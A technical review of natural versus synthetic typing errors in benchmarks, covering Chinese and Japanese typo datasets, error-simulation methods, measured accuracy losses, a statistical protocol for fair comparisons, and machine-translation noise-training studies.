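| SIGHAN 2013 | Exam essays by 13- and 14-year-olds | 700 sample sentences and two tests of 1,000 sentences | Similar shapes and similar sounds, marked by teachers |
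| SIGHAN 2014 | Essays by foreign learners | 3,437 training and 1,062 test items | Learners' errors, 1.5 per item |
| SIGHAN 2015 | Essays by foreign learners in a computer-based exam | 970 training essays with 3,143 errors, and 1,100 test passages | Learners' errors; half the test passages have none |
| CSCD-NS | Weibo posts by native speakers | 40,000 sentences, 46% with errors | Almost all similar in sound, half of them valid words |
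| Japanese Wikipedia Typo Dataset | Corrections in Wikipedia's edit history | Over 500,000 pairs of a typo and its correction | Wrong, missing and extra characters, and wrong kanji conversions |

Hu, Meng and Zhou describe the writers of all three SIGHAN sets as "Chinese learners", which in their usage includes teenage students. Tseng and colleagues state that the 2013 writers were native speakers, so the 2013 essays are suited to studying native handwriting. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *CLP 2014 Bake-off*, describe the next set as written by foreign learners. All three sets use the traditional characters of Taiwan, whereas CSCD-NS uses the simplified characters of mainland China. Converting between the two can remove or create look-alikes.

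None of the SIGHAN sets shows how often people make errors. In one of the 2013 tests, about 0.5% of characters were wrong, but the organisers had first deleted most of the correct sentences.

Figures from CSCD-NS suggest that roughly 5% of the sentences in its source posts contained an error. Hu, Meng and Zhou split over two million posts into eight million sentences and ran an error detector over them, which discarded 91.2% as correct. They checked 2,000 of the discarded sentences and found errors in 0.8%. People then annotated a random part of the remaining 700,000, and 46% of the sentences they kept contained an error. If those shares hold throughout, the detector caught about 320,000 sentences with errors and missed about 60,000. The estimate ignores the ambiguous or ungrammatical sentences that annotators threw out. The paper's example post is a news item about an Olympic flag bearer,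 so some of the writers may have been professionals who type more carefully than chatbot users.

The detector also affects the error mix. By the same estimate, it missed about 15% of the sentences with errors, and it was trained mostly on the SIGHAN essays and artificial errors. If it missed errors that form valid words more often than other errors, the true share of word-level errors is above 49.4%.

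In *Building a Japanese Typo Dataset from Wikipedia's Revision History*, Tanaka, Murawaki and colleagues (2020) could not find typos by looking up each word in a dictionary, as collectors of French and English typos had done, because Japanese text has no spaces between words. Their follow-up paper, *日本語Wikipediaの編集履歴に基づく入力誤りデータセットと訂正システムの改良*, reports that the first version of the dataset contains no transpositions and acknowledges that they hadn't measured how many of the typos in the edit history their method had found.

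The GitHub Typo Corpus has Chinese and Japanese sections, but Hagiwara and Mita found that many of the most frequent edits in them correct English words. Others fix grammar, for example by replacing one Chinese particle pronounced "de" with another, or by adding missing Japanese particles such as "wo" and "ni".

### Making synthetic errors

The older technique uses confusion sets, which for Chinese list the characters that sound or look like a given one. The organisers of the 2013 competition supplied such lists, and the one for 可 includes the similar shapes 何, 河 and 奇. A program picks a character in a clean sentence and replaces it with a random member of its set. This simple method is sensible for handwriting or scanned text, but it is less realistic for typed text because it changes one character where a typist would change a word. If the program replaces only 毒 in 病毒 ("virus"), the result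 is a string that no input method would suggest.

Si and colleagues had three people retype each sentence of the test questions in four existing benchmarks, with each person using a different pinyin input method. To test how believable the resulting errors were, they showed two judges 160 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one sentence with a typist's errors and one with random same-sound replacements, and the judges were asked which was more likely to occur in real input. They chose the typist's sentence 87.5% of the time.

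Hu, Meng and Zhou instead simulate the input method. Their program works as follows:

1. It draws the number of errors for the sentence from the distribution in annotated data.
2. For each error, it draws whether the result should be word-level or character-level.
3. It picks a suitable word in the sentence.
4. It draws whether the new sound should be the same, similar or dissimilar.
5. It writes the pinyin for that sound.
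6. It gives Google's input method the correct text before the word, followed by the pinyin, and collects the suggestions.
7. If the top suggestion is the original word, it takes the second or third at random. Otherwise it takes the top one.
8. A language model rates how surprising the old and new sentences are. The program keeps the error only if the new sentence is more surprising by a set margin, because a suggestion can also produce a perfectly good sentence.

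For 适中的 (shìzhōng de, "moderate"), the simulation produced 始终的 (shǐzhōng de, "constant"). A confusion set produced 誓中的, which isn't a word.

To find out which errors prepare a model better, Hu, Meng and Zhou used each technique to add errors to the same 271,000 sentences. They also used an existing set of errors in those sentences, produced by speech recognition, which also confuses similar sounds. They trained four spelling correctors on each set of errors, trained them further on the real errors in CSCD-NS, and tested them on Weibo sentences held back from training. The table shows F1 scores for the corrected characters. Its top row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, without synthetic errors.

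| Synthetic errors used before the real ones | BERT | Soft-Masked BERT | BART | Baichuan2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
| Confusion sets | 64.5 | 67.4 | 43.0 | 54.3 |
| Speech recognition | 68.4 | 71.3 | 44.9 | 56.8 |
| Simulated input method | 70.4 | 72.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 |

Training on errors from confusion sets barely improved any of the four models. Errors from the simulated input method added three to five points, only one or two more than errors from speech recognition. Some of that lead may come from a closer match to the test data, because the simulation copies its mix of errors from CSCD-NS, which also supplied the test. The gaps were much wider when BERT was trained only on synthetic errors. It scored 19.6 with confusion sets, 42.2 with speech recognition and 46.7 with the simulated input method.

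The margin in step 8 controls how obvious the errors are. BERT, trained only on simulated errors, scored 46.7 when the program kept every error that made the sentence even slightly more surprising. With a margin of 50% it scored 16.1, because only glaring errors were left in the training data and it learned to find few others. A high margin would also remove from a test the subtle errors that people overlook.

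The simulation's designers acknowledge that it has gaps. It never types initials, although typists in the retyping study did so 31% of the time, and it ignores the nine-key layout that many people use on phones. It also chooses wrong words by a fixed rule, while a person may choose a wrong word because they used it last.

Training a model on random same-sound character replacements is also an unreliable remedy for typing errors. Si and colleagues added such replacements to the training data of RoBERTa-wwm, an older Chinese language model. On reading comprehension, its score fell from 60.8% to 53.0% on retyped questions and by ten points on clean ones. The same training raised its score on recognising retyped paraphrases from 42.8% to 48.3%.

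### How much models lose

Si and colleagues found large losses from the typists' errors:

| Task | Clean | Retyped |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, exact answers | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| Turning questions into database queries, exact matches | 44.9% | 28.9% |
| Translation into English, BLEU | 23.2 | 16.4 |

These figures overstate what users would lose. The typists had to keep up a minimum speed and could not correct anything, and 17% to 19% of the characters came out wrong. The text is comparable to the touchscreen recordings without corrections, not to a message someone has checked before sending. The models are also old.

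A paraphrase test in the same benchmark shows how errors can seem to improve a model. RoBERTa-wwm recognised 78.9% of true paraphrases in clean text and 42.8% after retyping. On pairs that weren't paraphrases, its accuracy rose from 65.8% to 81.9%. The model had learned to treat shared words as a sign of a paraphrase. Typos reduced the overlap, so it labelled fewer pairs of either kind as paraphrases. Testers should therefore report accuracy separately for each correct label.

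Most results on large language models and Chinese errors concern correction. Given ten examples, GPT-4 scored 54.3 on whole sentences in CSCD-NS and ChatGPT scored 51.1, compared with 64.1 for the much smaller BERT after training on the data. These scores are weak evidence of whether the chatbots understood the sentences, because the task requires each correction to have the same length as the error and a similar sound, and 82% of ChatGPT's changes altered the length. Among errors that sound exactly like the right word, GPT-4 scored 61.1 on those that form valid words (word-level errors) and 71.1 on those that don't (character-level errors).

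*Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) reports a similar gap on a revised version of the SIGHAN 2015 test. Baichuan2, a Chinese large language model, scored 61.0, and a small specialised corrector scored 75.2. Combining them raised the score to 79.6 and cut the false-alarm rate from 8.3% to 4.1%. Larger models in the same family weren't consistently better.

Mibayashi and Ohshima measured how errors in questions affect models' answers, rather than how well models correct the errors. They gave 384 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks to eleven open models that handle Japanese and have 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They changed 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question and left the answer options unchanged.

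| Change to the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Wrong letter in the Latin spelling, then conversion | 54.2% |
| Two letters swapped in the Latin spelling, then conversion | 56.2% |
| Kanji with the same sound but another meaning | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Wide letters and digits instead of normal ones | 61.0% |

Mibayashi and Ohshima conclude that models cope well with wrong kanji and badly with garbled text. In English, by contrast, homophones hurt GPT-3.5 more than altered letters did. But the small losses in the lower rows may partly reflect how few questions the program could change. It replaced only words on a prepared list of homophones, and the changes in the two bottom rows need Latin letters or digits, which everyday Japanese questions often lack. On one benchmark, a test of common sense, four of the eleven models scored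 the same on the clean questions and in all three of those conditions, which would be unlikely if most of the questions had changed. Mibayashi and Ohshima don't report how many did.

The losses in the upper rows may be larger than real typing errors would cause. The program converts altered letters less well than an ordinary input method does. When "tango" (単語, "word") became "hango", the program produced 派n後, with a stray "n". Japanese software normally reads "hango" as はんご and could offer 反語 ("irony"), a real word. People also see the converted text before they accept it, and they would probably notice 派n後 and retype it. A wrong kanji with the right sound is easier to overlook, so it is probably more common in the text that reaches a model.

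A better Japanese test would have volunteers retype the questions on computers and phones, using their normal input method and correcting any errors they notice. The tester could then report each model's accuracy on only the questions that still contain errors, alongside its accuracy on the clean versions of those questions.

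## Injecting the errors and comparing conditions fairly

To learn whether natural and synthetic errors affect a model differently, a tester needs two versions of the same benchmark questions, one with each kind of error. The versions should otherwise differ as little as possible. The procedure has six steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a performance gap unrelated to the errors.

### 1. Choose a source of natural errors

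The most faithful source of natural errors is text that people misspelled, paired with a corrected version. DL-Typo, a search dataset described in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024), has 60 misspelled queries with manual corrections. The tester uses the original queries as the natural condition and the corrections as the clean one, then inserts errors into the corrections to create the synthetic condition. Such sets are small, and the person correcting them may change more than the spelling. If the two versions differ in word order or length, the measured drop in performance includes the effect of rewording.

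A tester can also have people retype benchmark questions. In *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021), three typists retyped 1,190 reading-comprehension questions without being able to see or correct what they typed, and 48% of the questions still contained no errors. The average loss over all the questions is therefore about half the loss on the questions with errors, and a report should give both.

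Using an error table takes the least effort, but it can alter only the words it contains. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a misspelling, and *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* reports a similar test at its maximum setting.

| Language | Words in Belinkov and Bisk's table | Test words they could alter | Words altered in the later study |
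|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65,156 | 41% | 54% |
| German | 1,344 | 40% | 39% |
| Czech | 6,036 | 51% | 25% |

Both studies used the same kinds of sources, so the French and Czech gaps may come from how each study matched words to its table. In the later study, a nominal setting of 25% altered 13% of the words in French, 10% in German and 6% in Czech. A comparison of the three languages at "25% noise" would therefore involve different amounts of damage.

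A table with only 1,344 German words can alter 40% of the words in a text because it includes very common ones. For words of more than four letters, Belinkov and Bisk's coverage fell to 25% in German and 32% in Czech. Essay writers misspell long and rare words most often, so these tables put too many errors in short, common words. A tester can detect this by comparing the average length of the altered words with that of the misspelled words in a collection of real errors.

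Tables of misspellings also produce the same errors repeatedly. Belinkov and Bisk's tables had two or three misspellings per word on average, so a word that occurs 300 times in a benchmark appears in the same few forms. The result may then depend on how well the model handles those particular forms. To check, the tester can remove the ten most frequent misspellings and see whether the performance loss changes much.

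How the program picks among the misspellings matters too. Belinkov and Bisk gave each an equal chance. Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, picked them according to how often they occur in Wikipedia edits. Their Spanish table replaces "de" ("of") with "del" in 52% of cases and with "dë" in 4%. If all five replacements were equally likely, "dë" would appear five times as often. Since "del" is a correct Spanish word, that entry probably includes changes of wording as well as misspellings.

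Errors from a table also lose their original context, which is why Ravichander and colleagues classify them as synthetic.

Finally, the table's misspellings may have appeared in a model's training data, since Wikipedia's old revisions and lists of common misspellings are public. A tester can check whether this helps the model by comparing the performance loss caused by errors from a public table with the loss caused by newly collected errors of the same length and edit distance.

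### 2. Match the two conditions

The tester should create the natural version first and then make the synthetic version match it in the number of words changed, the length of those words, and the edit distance. Here is an invented example:

| Version | Question | Words changed | Average length of changed words | Edits per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | How many calendar days does the government give tenants? | None | | |
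| Natural | How many calender days does the goverment give tenants? | 2 of 9 | 9 letters | 1 |
| Synthetic, matched | How many calqndar days does the govternment give tenants? | 2 of 9 | 9 letters | 1 |
| Synthetic, unmatched | Hzw many calendar days dpes the government give tenants? | 2 of 9 | 3.5 letters | 1 |

The unmatched version has as many errors as the natural one, but they fall on words the reader hardly needs. For that reason alone, they would probably lower the model's performance less.

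In the matched version, the synthetic generator put errors in the same two words as the person did. This isolates the form of the error, so it is the right way to test whether "calqndar" is harder to read than "calender". It also removes any effect of the generator's choice of words. To judge a whole generator, then, the tester should let it choose the words and match only the number changed.

*NoiseQA* shows how much unmatched error rates can distort a comparison. The typists introduced errors into 7.4% of words, and the keyboard-based program into 23.9%. The older language model BERT scored 84.7 on clean questions, 81.8 on retyped ones and 73.6 on synthetic ones, so its score fell nearly four times as much with synthetic errors. But for each percentage point of damaged words, its score fell 0.38 points with the typists' errors and 0.46 with the program's. If losses grow in proportion to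 the error rate, most of the gap came from the difference in error rates.

Equal error rates do not ensure a fair comparison if the errors fall on different kinds of word. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that most of their models lost more accuracy in English than in other languages. But the errors inserted into the inference benchmark XNLI damaged 4,475 verbs in English and between 2,227 and 2,537 in each of Spanish, German and French, so the English items may have been harder to understand. In the same study, models were more sensitive to errors in XNLI than in a benchmark of short spoken-style requests, but XNLI items contained about 3.8 errors each, compared with about 1.3 per request.

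Search experiments suggest that the effect of typos depends on which words contain them. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022), when typos could fall on any word except function words such as "the", the basic system's recall in its first 1,000 results was 66.2%. When they fell on the words that best distinguish one query from another, recall was 59.7%. *Adv-BERT* (2020) also reports more damage from typos in informative words.

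Testers should not match the number of tokens across conditions, because errors do harm partly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, point out that a typo can change token boundaries, remove clues about which word is meant, or change the meaning. To isolate the first effect, they split unchanged text into different tokens from the model's vocabulary. With an open model, a tester can add this as a condition. If resplitting the clean words lowers accuracy as much as misspelling them does, the token boundaries probably explain most of the loss.

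### 3. Decide which parts of the prompt may change

A benchmark prompt often contains instructions, worked examples, a passage, a question and answer options. A user would type only some of these. Ravichander and colleagues put errors in the questions and left the passages clean, as if a user had typed a question about an existing document. Zhao and colleagues kept the instructions clean to avoid altering the task.

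Errors in an instruction such as "Answer with one letter" can make a model write a full sentence that the scoring program cannot read. The program then marks the answer wrong even if it is correct. A rising share of unreadable answers is a sign of this problem, so researchers should report that share for every condition.

Many testers also protect certain words from errors. MulTypo, for instance, leaves numbers unchanged, though Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes its errors slightly less realistic. Cooper Stickland and colleagues removed number-only edits from their error table, since Wikipedia editors often change a date or figure to correct a fact rather than a typo. Names can also go unchanged without any rule, because error tables contain few of them.

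Errors in numbers and names may hurt users most. If someone types "51 mg" for "15 mg", the result is still a valid number, so the spelling doesn't reveal the mistake. Readers can usually recover a misspelled ordinary word from context, but they may not be able to recover a rare surname or product code.

A coding test that keeps typos out of the names of software libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, will miss how models handle misspelled names. In 2025, researchers misspelled library names in coding requests and found that models often used the wrong name as given. The resulting program will fail if no library has that name, and the user could install the wrong software if a stranger has published something under it.

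The main comparison should protect the same list of numbers and names from errors in both conditions, and a separate test should cover errors in them. If the synthetic program can alter numbers but the error table contains none, the synthetic errors will look more harmful on maths questions for that reason alone. The separate test also needs a different scoring rule. When an error changes a dose to "51 mg", the original answer no longer fits the prompt, so the tester should record whether the model questions the implausible dose. When an error changes a library name, the tester should record whether the model uses the wrong name, corrects it silently, or corrects it and tells the user.

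### 4. Confirm that the right answer is unchanged

Cooper Stickland and colleagues altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the words in sentences from a set of flight enquiries, then asked language experts whether each sentence was realistic and whether its labels still applied. The experts accepted up to 20% in German and 10% in French and Spanish, but only 5% in Hindi. On XNLI, they considered anything above 5% unrealistic, partly because the errors sometimes changed whether one sentence followed from the other.

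Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues altered 9% to 15% of the words in XNLI, well above that limit.

A tester can have people answer a random sample of the altered questions without seeing the originals. Suppose the correct answer has changed in 2 of 200 sampled questions, or 1%. If the model's accuracy falls by three percentage points, up to one of those points could come from faulty questions.

When a check covers every item, the tester should remove a faulty item from all the conditions, including the clean one, so that every score comes from the same set of questions. The tester should not use the models' answers to decide which items to inspect, because checking only the questions that models got wrong would remove true failures along with the faulty items and make the loss look too small.

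### 5. Draw several noisy versions of each item

A single random draw of errors may hit or miss the most important word in a question. The search experiments with DL-Typo also used a larger benchmark, for which the researchers generated ten misspelled versions of every query and averaged the scores. Text with natural typing errors comes in only one version, so researchers can gain precision only by adding items.

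The tester should average the scores over the versions, because keeping only the lowest-scoring one would turn the test into a search for adversarial errors. The tester should also report the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices, so that others can recreate the same versions.

Models also vary their answers to the same prompt. Averaging several answers at the normal temperature is a safer way to reduce this variation than lowering the temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance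 between questions triples, and extra answers to the same question can't reduce it.

### 6. Report paired differences with intervals

Because every question appears in each condition, the tester can subtract the noisy score from the clean score for each question and then average the differences. This removes most of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between samples of questions, is the square root of V/n, where V is the variance of the differences and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

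Treating the noisy versions of one question as independent observations makes the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Its remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the versions of each, recalculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The same method works for the relative drop, which has no simple formula for its standard error.

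Translations of one question also belong in one group. On MGSM, a set of maths questions in several languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after grouping the translations and 0.86 without it.

Testing several models at several error rates raises the chance of a false positive. Across 20 comparisons with no real effects, an average of one will look significant at the 5% level. The software library *evalci* (2026) can apply Holm's correction, in which the smallest of the 20 p-values must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. The correction should cover every comparison the tester ran, including those left out of the report.

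Before inserting any errors, the tester should run the model on the clean questions twice, once with the original text and once with text passed through the error program at an error rate of zero. The average difference between the runs should be close to zero. If it isn't, the program may be changing spaces or punctuation.

### A worked design

Suppose a model answers 80% of clean questions correctly, and the tester expects natural errors to lower this to 77%. The errors turn 8% of all answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The difference for each question is then 1, −1 or 0, and V = 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03², or about 0.129. Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed:

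n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the expected drop, 0.03. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The tester needs about 1,130 questions. Without pairing, the tester would need about 2,940 in each condition.

Extra answers reduce this number, because V has three parts:

V = ω² + σ_c²/K_c + σ_n²/K_n

ω² is the variation in the true effect between questions. σ_c² is the chance variation in the clean answers, and σ_n² is the variation between noisy versions, including chance variation in the answers. K_c and K_n are the numbers of clean answers and noisy versions per question. Suppose the three variances are 0.029, 0.040 and 0.060. The second is plausible: in the HIVE experiments, repeating a clean test changed 7.5% of the answers, which implies a variance of about 0.0375 if every change was between right and wrong.

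| Clean answers per question | Noisy versions per question | V | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.129 | 1,130 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.081 | 710 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.049 | 430 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.040 | 350 |

Going from five noisy versions to 20 saves only 80 questions, because more versions can't reduce the variation between questions.

Comparing natural with synthetic errors usually takes more questions than detecting the drop from either one, because the gap between them is smaller. If synthetic errors lower the score by five points and natural ones by three, the gap is two points. The clean score cancels out, so V depends only on the two noisy conditions. If ω² is 0.020 for the gap and σ_n² is 0.060 for each condition, using five versions of each question per condition gives V = 0.044. The tester then needs about 860 questions.

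A sensible design would therefore start with 1,000 questions, which leaves room to discard faulty ones. Each model would answer the clean version of each question five times, and answer five versions with natural errors and five with synthetic errors once each, for 15,000 answers per model. If all the questions survive and the natural errors lower the score by three points, the 95% interval for that drop runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points. Treating the 5,000 pairs of clean and noisy answers as independent would give 2.0 to 4.0, which is too narrow.

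By contrast, a set of 60 items with real typos, like DL-Typo, could reliably detect only drops of about 13 points or more, given one answer per version and V = 0.129.

The tester has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, because a gap that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that synthetic errors are a good substitute for natural ones. Suppose the gap on the 1,000 questions is 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 1.8. If the limit was two points, the two kinds of error are close enough for this model and benchmark. If the limit was one point, the test is inconclusive and needs more questions.

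## What translation experiments showed about synthetic and natural noise

The dispute over whether synthetic perturbations can substitute for natural noise began with two studies of machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk found that training a system on synthetic noise barely helped it with human errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, a 2019 paper by Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, reported large gains. Both teams translated French, German and Czech into English, drew their human errors from the same kinds of sources, and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

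### Three systems and five kinds of noise

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems that read spelling in different ways. All predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

- charCNN builds a representation of each word from its letters, using filters that cover six characters at a time. Belinkov and Bisk trained it themselves on transcripts of TED talks.
- char2char reads and writes single characters and has no notion of a word. They used a ready-trained version.
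- Nematus splits words into fragments, much as the tokenizers of current language models do. This version was also ready-trained.

They then corrupted a test set of TED talks in five ways:

| Noise | "noise" becomes | Words altered |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of two adjacent letters inside the word | nosie | All words of four or more letters |
| Middle scramble (first and last letters stay) | nisoe | All words of four or more letters |
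| Full scramble | iones | All words |
| Neighbouring key replaces one letter | noide | All words |
| Natural errors from an error table | Whatever misspelling the table holds | 40% in German, 51% in Czech |

A full scramble destroyed the translations, with scores between 0.3 and 1.7. The table below shows the two kinds of noise that most resemble typing errors. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

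| Language and system | Clean | Neighbouring key | Natural | Retained, neighbouring key | Retained, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 6.40 | 14.02 | 18% | 40% |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 2.96 | 12.68 | 10% | 42% |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 0.61 | 10.68 | 2% | 31% |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 7.13 | 10.20 | 27% | 39% |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 2.88 | 11.42 | 11% | 44% |
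| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 1.41 | 11.88 | 5% | 40% |

Ranked by raw score, the German systems come in the same order under synthetic and natural noise (a rank correlation of 1), and the Czech systems come in opposite orders (−1). But the systems start from different clean scores, and both correlations are less extreme when systems are ranked by the share of their clean score they retain. In German, charCNN and char2char swap places under natural errors, which gives a correlation of 0.5. In Czech, charCNN drops from first to last, which gives −0.5.

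Three systems are too few to support a conclusion in either direction. They can be ranked in only six ways, so two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six and be exactly reversed equally often. The Czech scores on natural errors are also within 1.7 points of each other, and Belinkov and Bisk give no confidence intervals.

The amount of noise probably explains part of the Czech reversal. A neighbouring-key typo in every word leaves Nematus with almost no intact fragments. The natural errors left about half of the Czech words untouched, and Nematus translates clean Czech better than the other two models. Its lead on the intact words may have been enough to put it first on natural errors.

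Belinkov and Bisk also tried correcting the natural errors before giving the texts to Google Translate. They used Google's spell checker and accepted its first suggestion each time. In German, natural errors had cut the translation score from 38.7 to 18.6, and spell checking raised it to 25.0. The French score rose from 16.7 to 21.4. The Czech score fell from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the checker often offered many possible word endings and its first suggestion was wrong.

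### What the systems learned from noisy training text

Belinkov and Bisk next trained charCNN on corrupted text, with correct translations as the target. They made one corrupted copy of the training set for each kind of noise. The German results show that the resulting robustness was narrow. Each row is a differently trained model, and each column is a version of the test set.

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Neighbouring key | Natural |
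|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Full scramble | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Neighbouring key | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Full scramble and neighbouring key | 32.03 | 31.57 | 31.58 | 31.23 | 15.59 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Full scramble, neighbouring key and natural | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

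A model trained on neighbouring-key typos translated text containing such typos almost as well as clean text, but it did no better on human errors than a model trained only on clean text. Compared with that baseline, models trained only on synthetic noise gained at most 1.6 points on human errors in German and 1.3 in French, and in Czech every such model scored lower.

The score of 34.59 for training on natural errors overstates how well a system could handle unfamiliar misspellings. The training and test errors came from the same small table, so the model could memorize many of them. The same procedure probably caused the drop on clean text from 34.79 to 25.79. The program replaced a word wherever the table had an entry for it, so the training data seldom contained the correct spelling of some very common words.

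To find out why synthetic noise had helped so little, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors. They attributed 34% to the sounds of the language, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% to omitted letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest were wrong verb forms, swapped letters, insertions and other errors. Because the sample was so small, each percentage could be off by about 15 points. The categories also overlap. They counted "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" as sound errors, but each also omits a letter. Deletions were therefore more common than 32% suggests, and none of the four types of synthetic noise deleted letters.

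### Adding deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues built their training noise from the four basic edit operations. Their program left each word unchanged with a probability of 60%, and deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped characters with a probability of 10% each. It chose positions and new letters at random, without using a keyboard layout, and generated new noise for each pass through the training text. The translation system was a transformer that, like charCNN, processed each word by applying filters to its characters. The researchers used natural errors only in the test.

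The German results depend heavily on how many words contained an error:

| Test words with a natural error | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 | −0.67 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 | 0.22 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 | 3.39 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 | 10.85 |

At the maximum error rate, training on random edits recovered half of the points lost to human errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The German system still scored about ten points lower on misspelled text than on clean text, so random edits were at best a partial substitute for human errors.

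The headline gain of 10.85 points also comes from text in which about 40% of words are misspelled. The gain was negligible when 2.4% of words were misspelled, and it was 1.15 points in French, where 3.3% were. Search queries suggest that people misspell perhaps 4% to 8% of words, so ordinary users of a translation service would have gained roughly one to three points, and users with clean text might have lost a fraction of a point.

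Karpukhin and colleagues then worked out which edit operations mattered, using German text with the maximum number of natural errors. They trained some systems on one kind of noise alone and others on all kinds but one. The score was 12.49 with no noise in training and 23.34 with all four kinds.

| Edit operation | Trained on this one alone | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
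| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion was the most useful operation, both alone and in combination with the others. Leaving it out lost 8.4 of the 10.85 points. Swaps added almost nothing to the other three. Substitution did slight harm alone, but omitting it lost 3.1 points, so it seems to help only alongside other noise. The French and Czech systems showed the same trend, though the paper doesn't give those figures.

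Part of the difference between 17.39 and 23.34 may come from the amount of noise, since training on one kind of noise put errors in 10% of the words, against 40% for the full mix. The systems in the right-hand column were each trained with one kind removed, so comparisons among them are more reliable.

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that the filters learn to recognise letters at fixed distances from each other. A substitution or a swap leaves the length of the word unchanged, but a deletion or insertion shifts every letter after it, so a system trained on shifted letters has to rely less on exact positions. They didn't test this explanation directly, and it would apply less clearly to a language model that processes tokens instead of letters.

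### How far the two results conflict

The two studies agree where they tested similar noise. Training on swaps alone changed the German score on natural errors by −0.65 points for Belinkov and Bisk and by +1.55 for Karpukhin and colleagues. Training on single-letter replacements changed it by −0.14 and −0.50, respectively. All four changes are small compared with the roughly 20 points lost to human errors. The large gain appeared only when the training noise included deletions and insertions, which Belinkov and Bisk did not test. Training on synthetic noise can therefore help with natural errors, but the benefit depends on the type of noise.

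Belinkov and Bisk also corrupted every word they could and reused the same corrupted copy throughout training, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words clean and varied the errors. This is a likely reason why noise training lowered scores on clean German text by about two points for Belinkov and Bisk but by less than one for Karpukhin and colleagues. It is a poor explanation of the difference on human errors, since training with deletions in only 10% of words added almost five points.

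The architecture's contribution is less clear. When trained on clean text, the transformer was no more robust than charCNN. With about 40% of the German words misspelled, its score fell from 34.20 to 12.49, while charCNN's fell from 34.79 to 14.02. But a transformer may learn more from the same noise. Testing this would have required training charCNN on deletions, or the transformer on one fixed and fully corrupted copy, and neither team did so.

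Noise training therefore seems to transfer to human errors to the extent that the noise includes the edits people make. This is consistent with the German sample, which had many missing letters, and with the later result that training on noise fitted to real errors recovered about half of the performance a translation system lost to Czech users' mistakes. A system can't learn from random deletions that Germans confuse "d" and "t" at the end of a word, which may be why about half of the loss remained.

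### Reddit posts as a test of typos

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their systems on MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations. Noise training made no real difference to the scores, which went from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. They call the result preliminary and attribute it to the posts, which differ from standard text mainly in new words, slang, emoticons and deliberate abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique".

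Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*. They started from a system trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, which scored 14.42 on the French posts. Further training on 100,000 sentences with artificial spelling errors, swear words, emoticons and stray function words lowered the score to 13.53. The score rose to 20.49 when they trained instead on clean French sentences that had been translated into English and back by systems trained on Reddit posts, which gave the sentences the style of Reddit. Training on about 19,000 real posts gave 23.74. The system mostly lacked familiarity with the way people write on Reddit, which the artificial noise couldn't supply.

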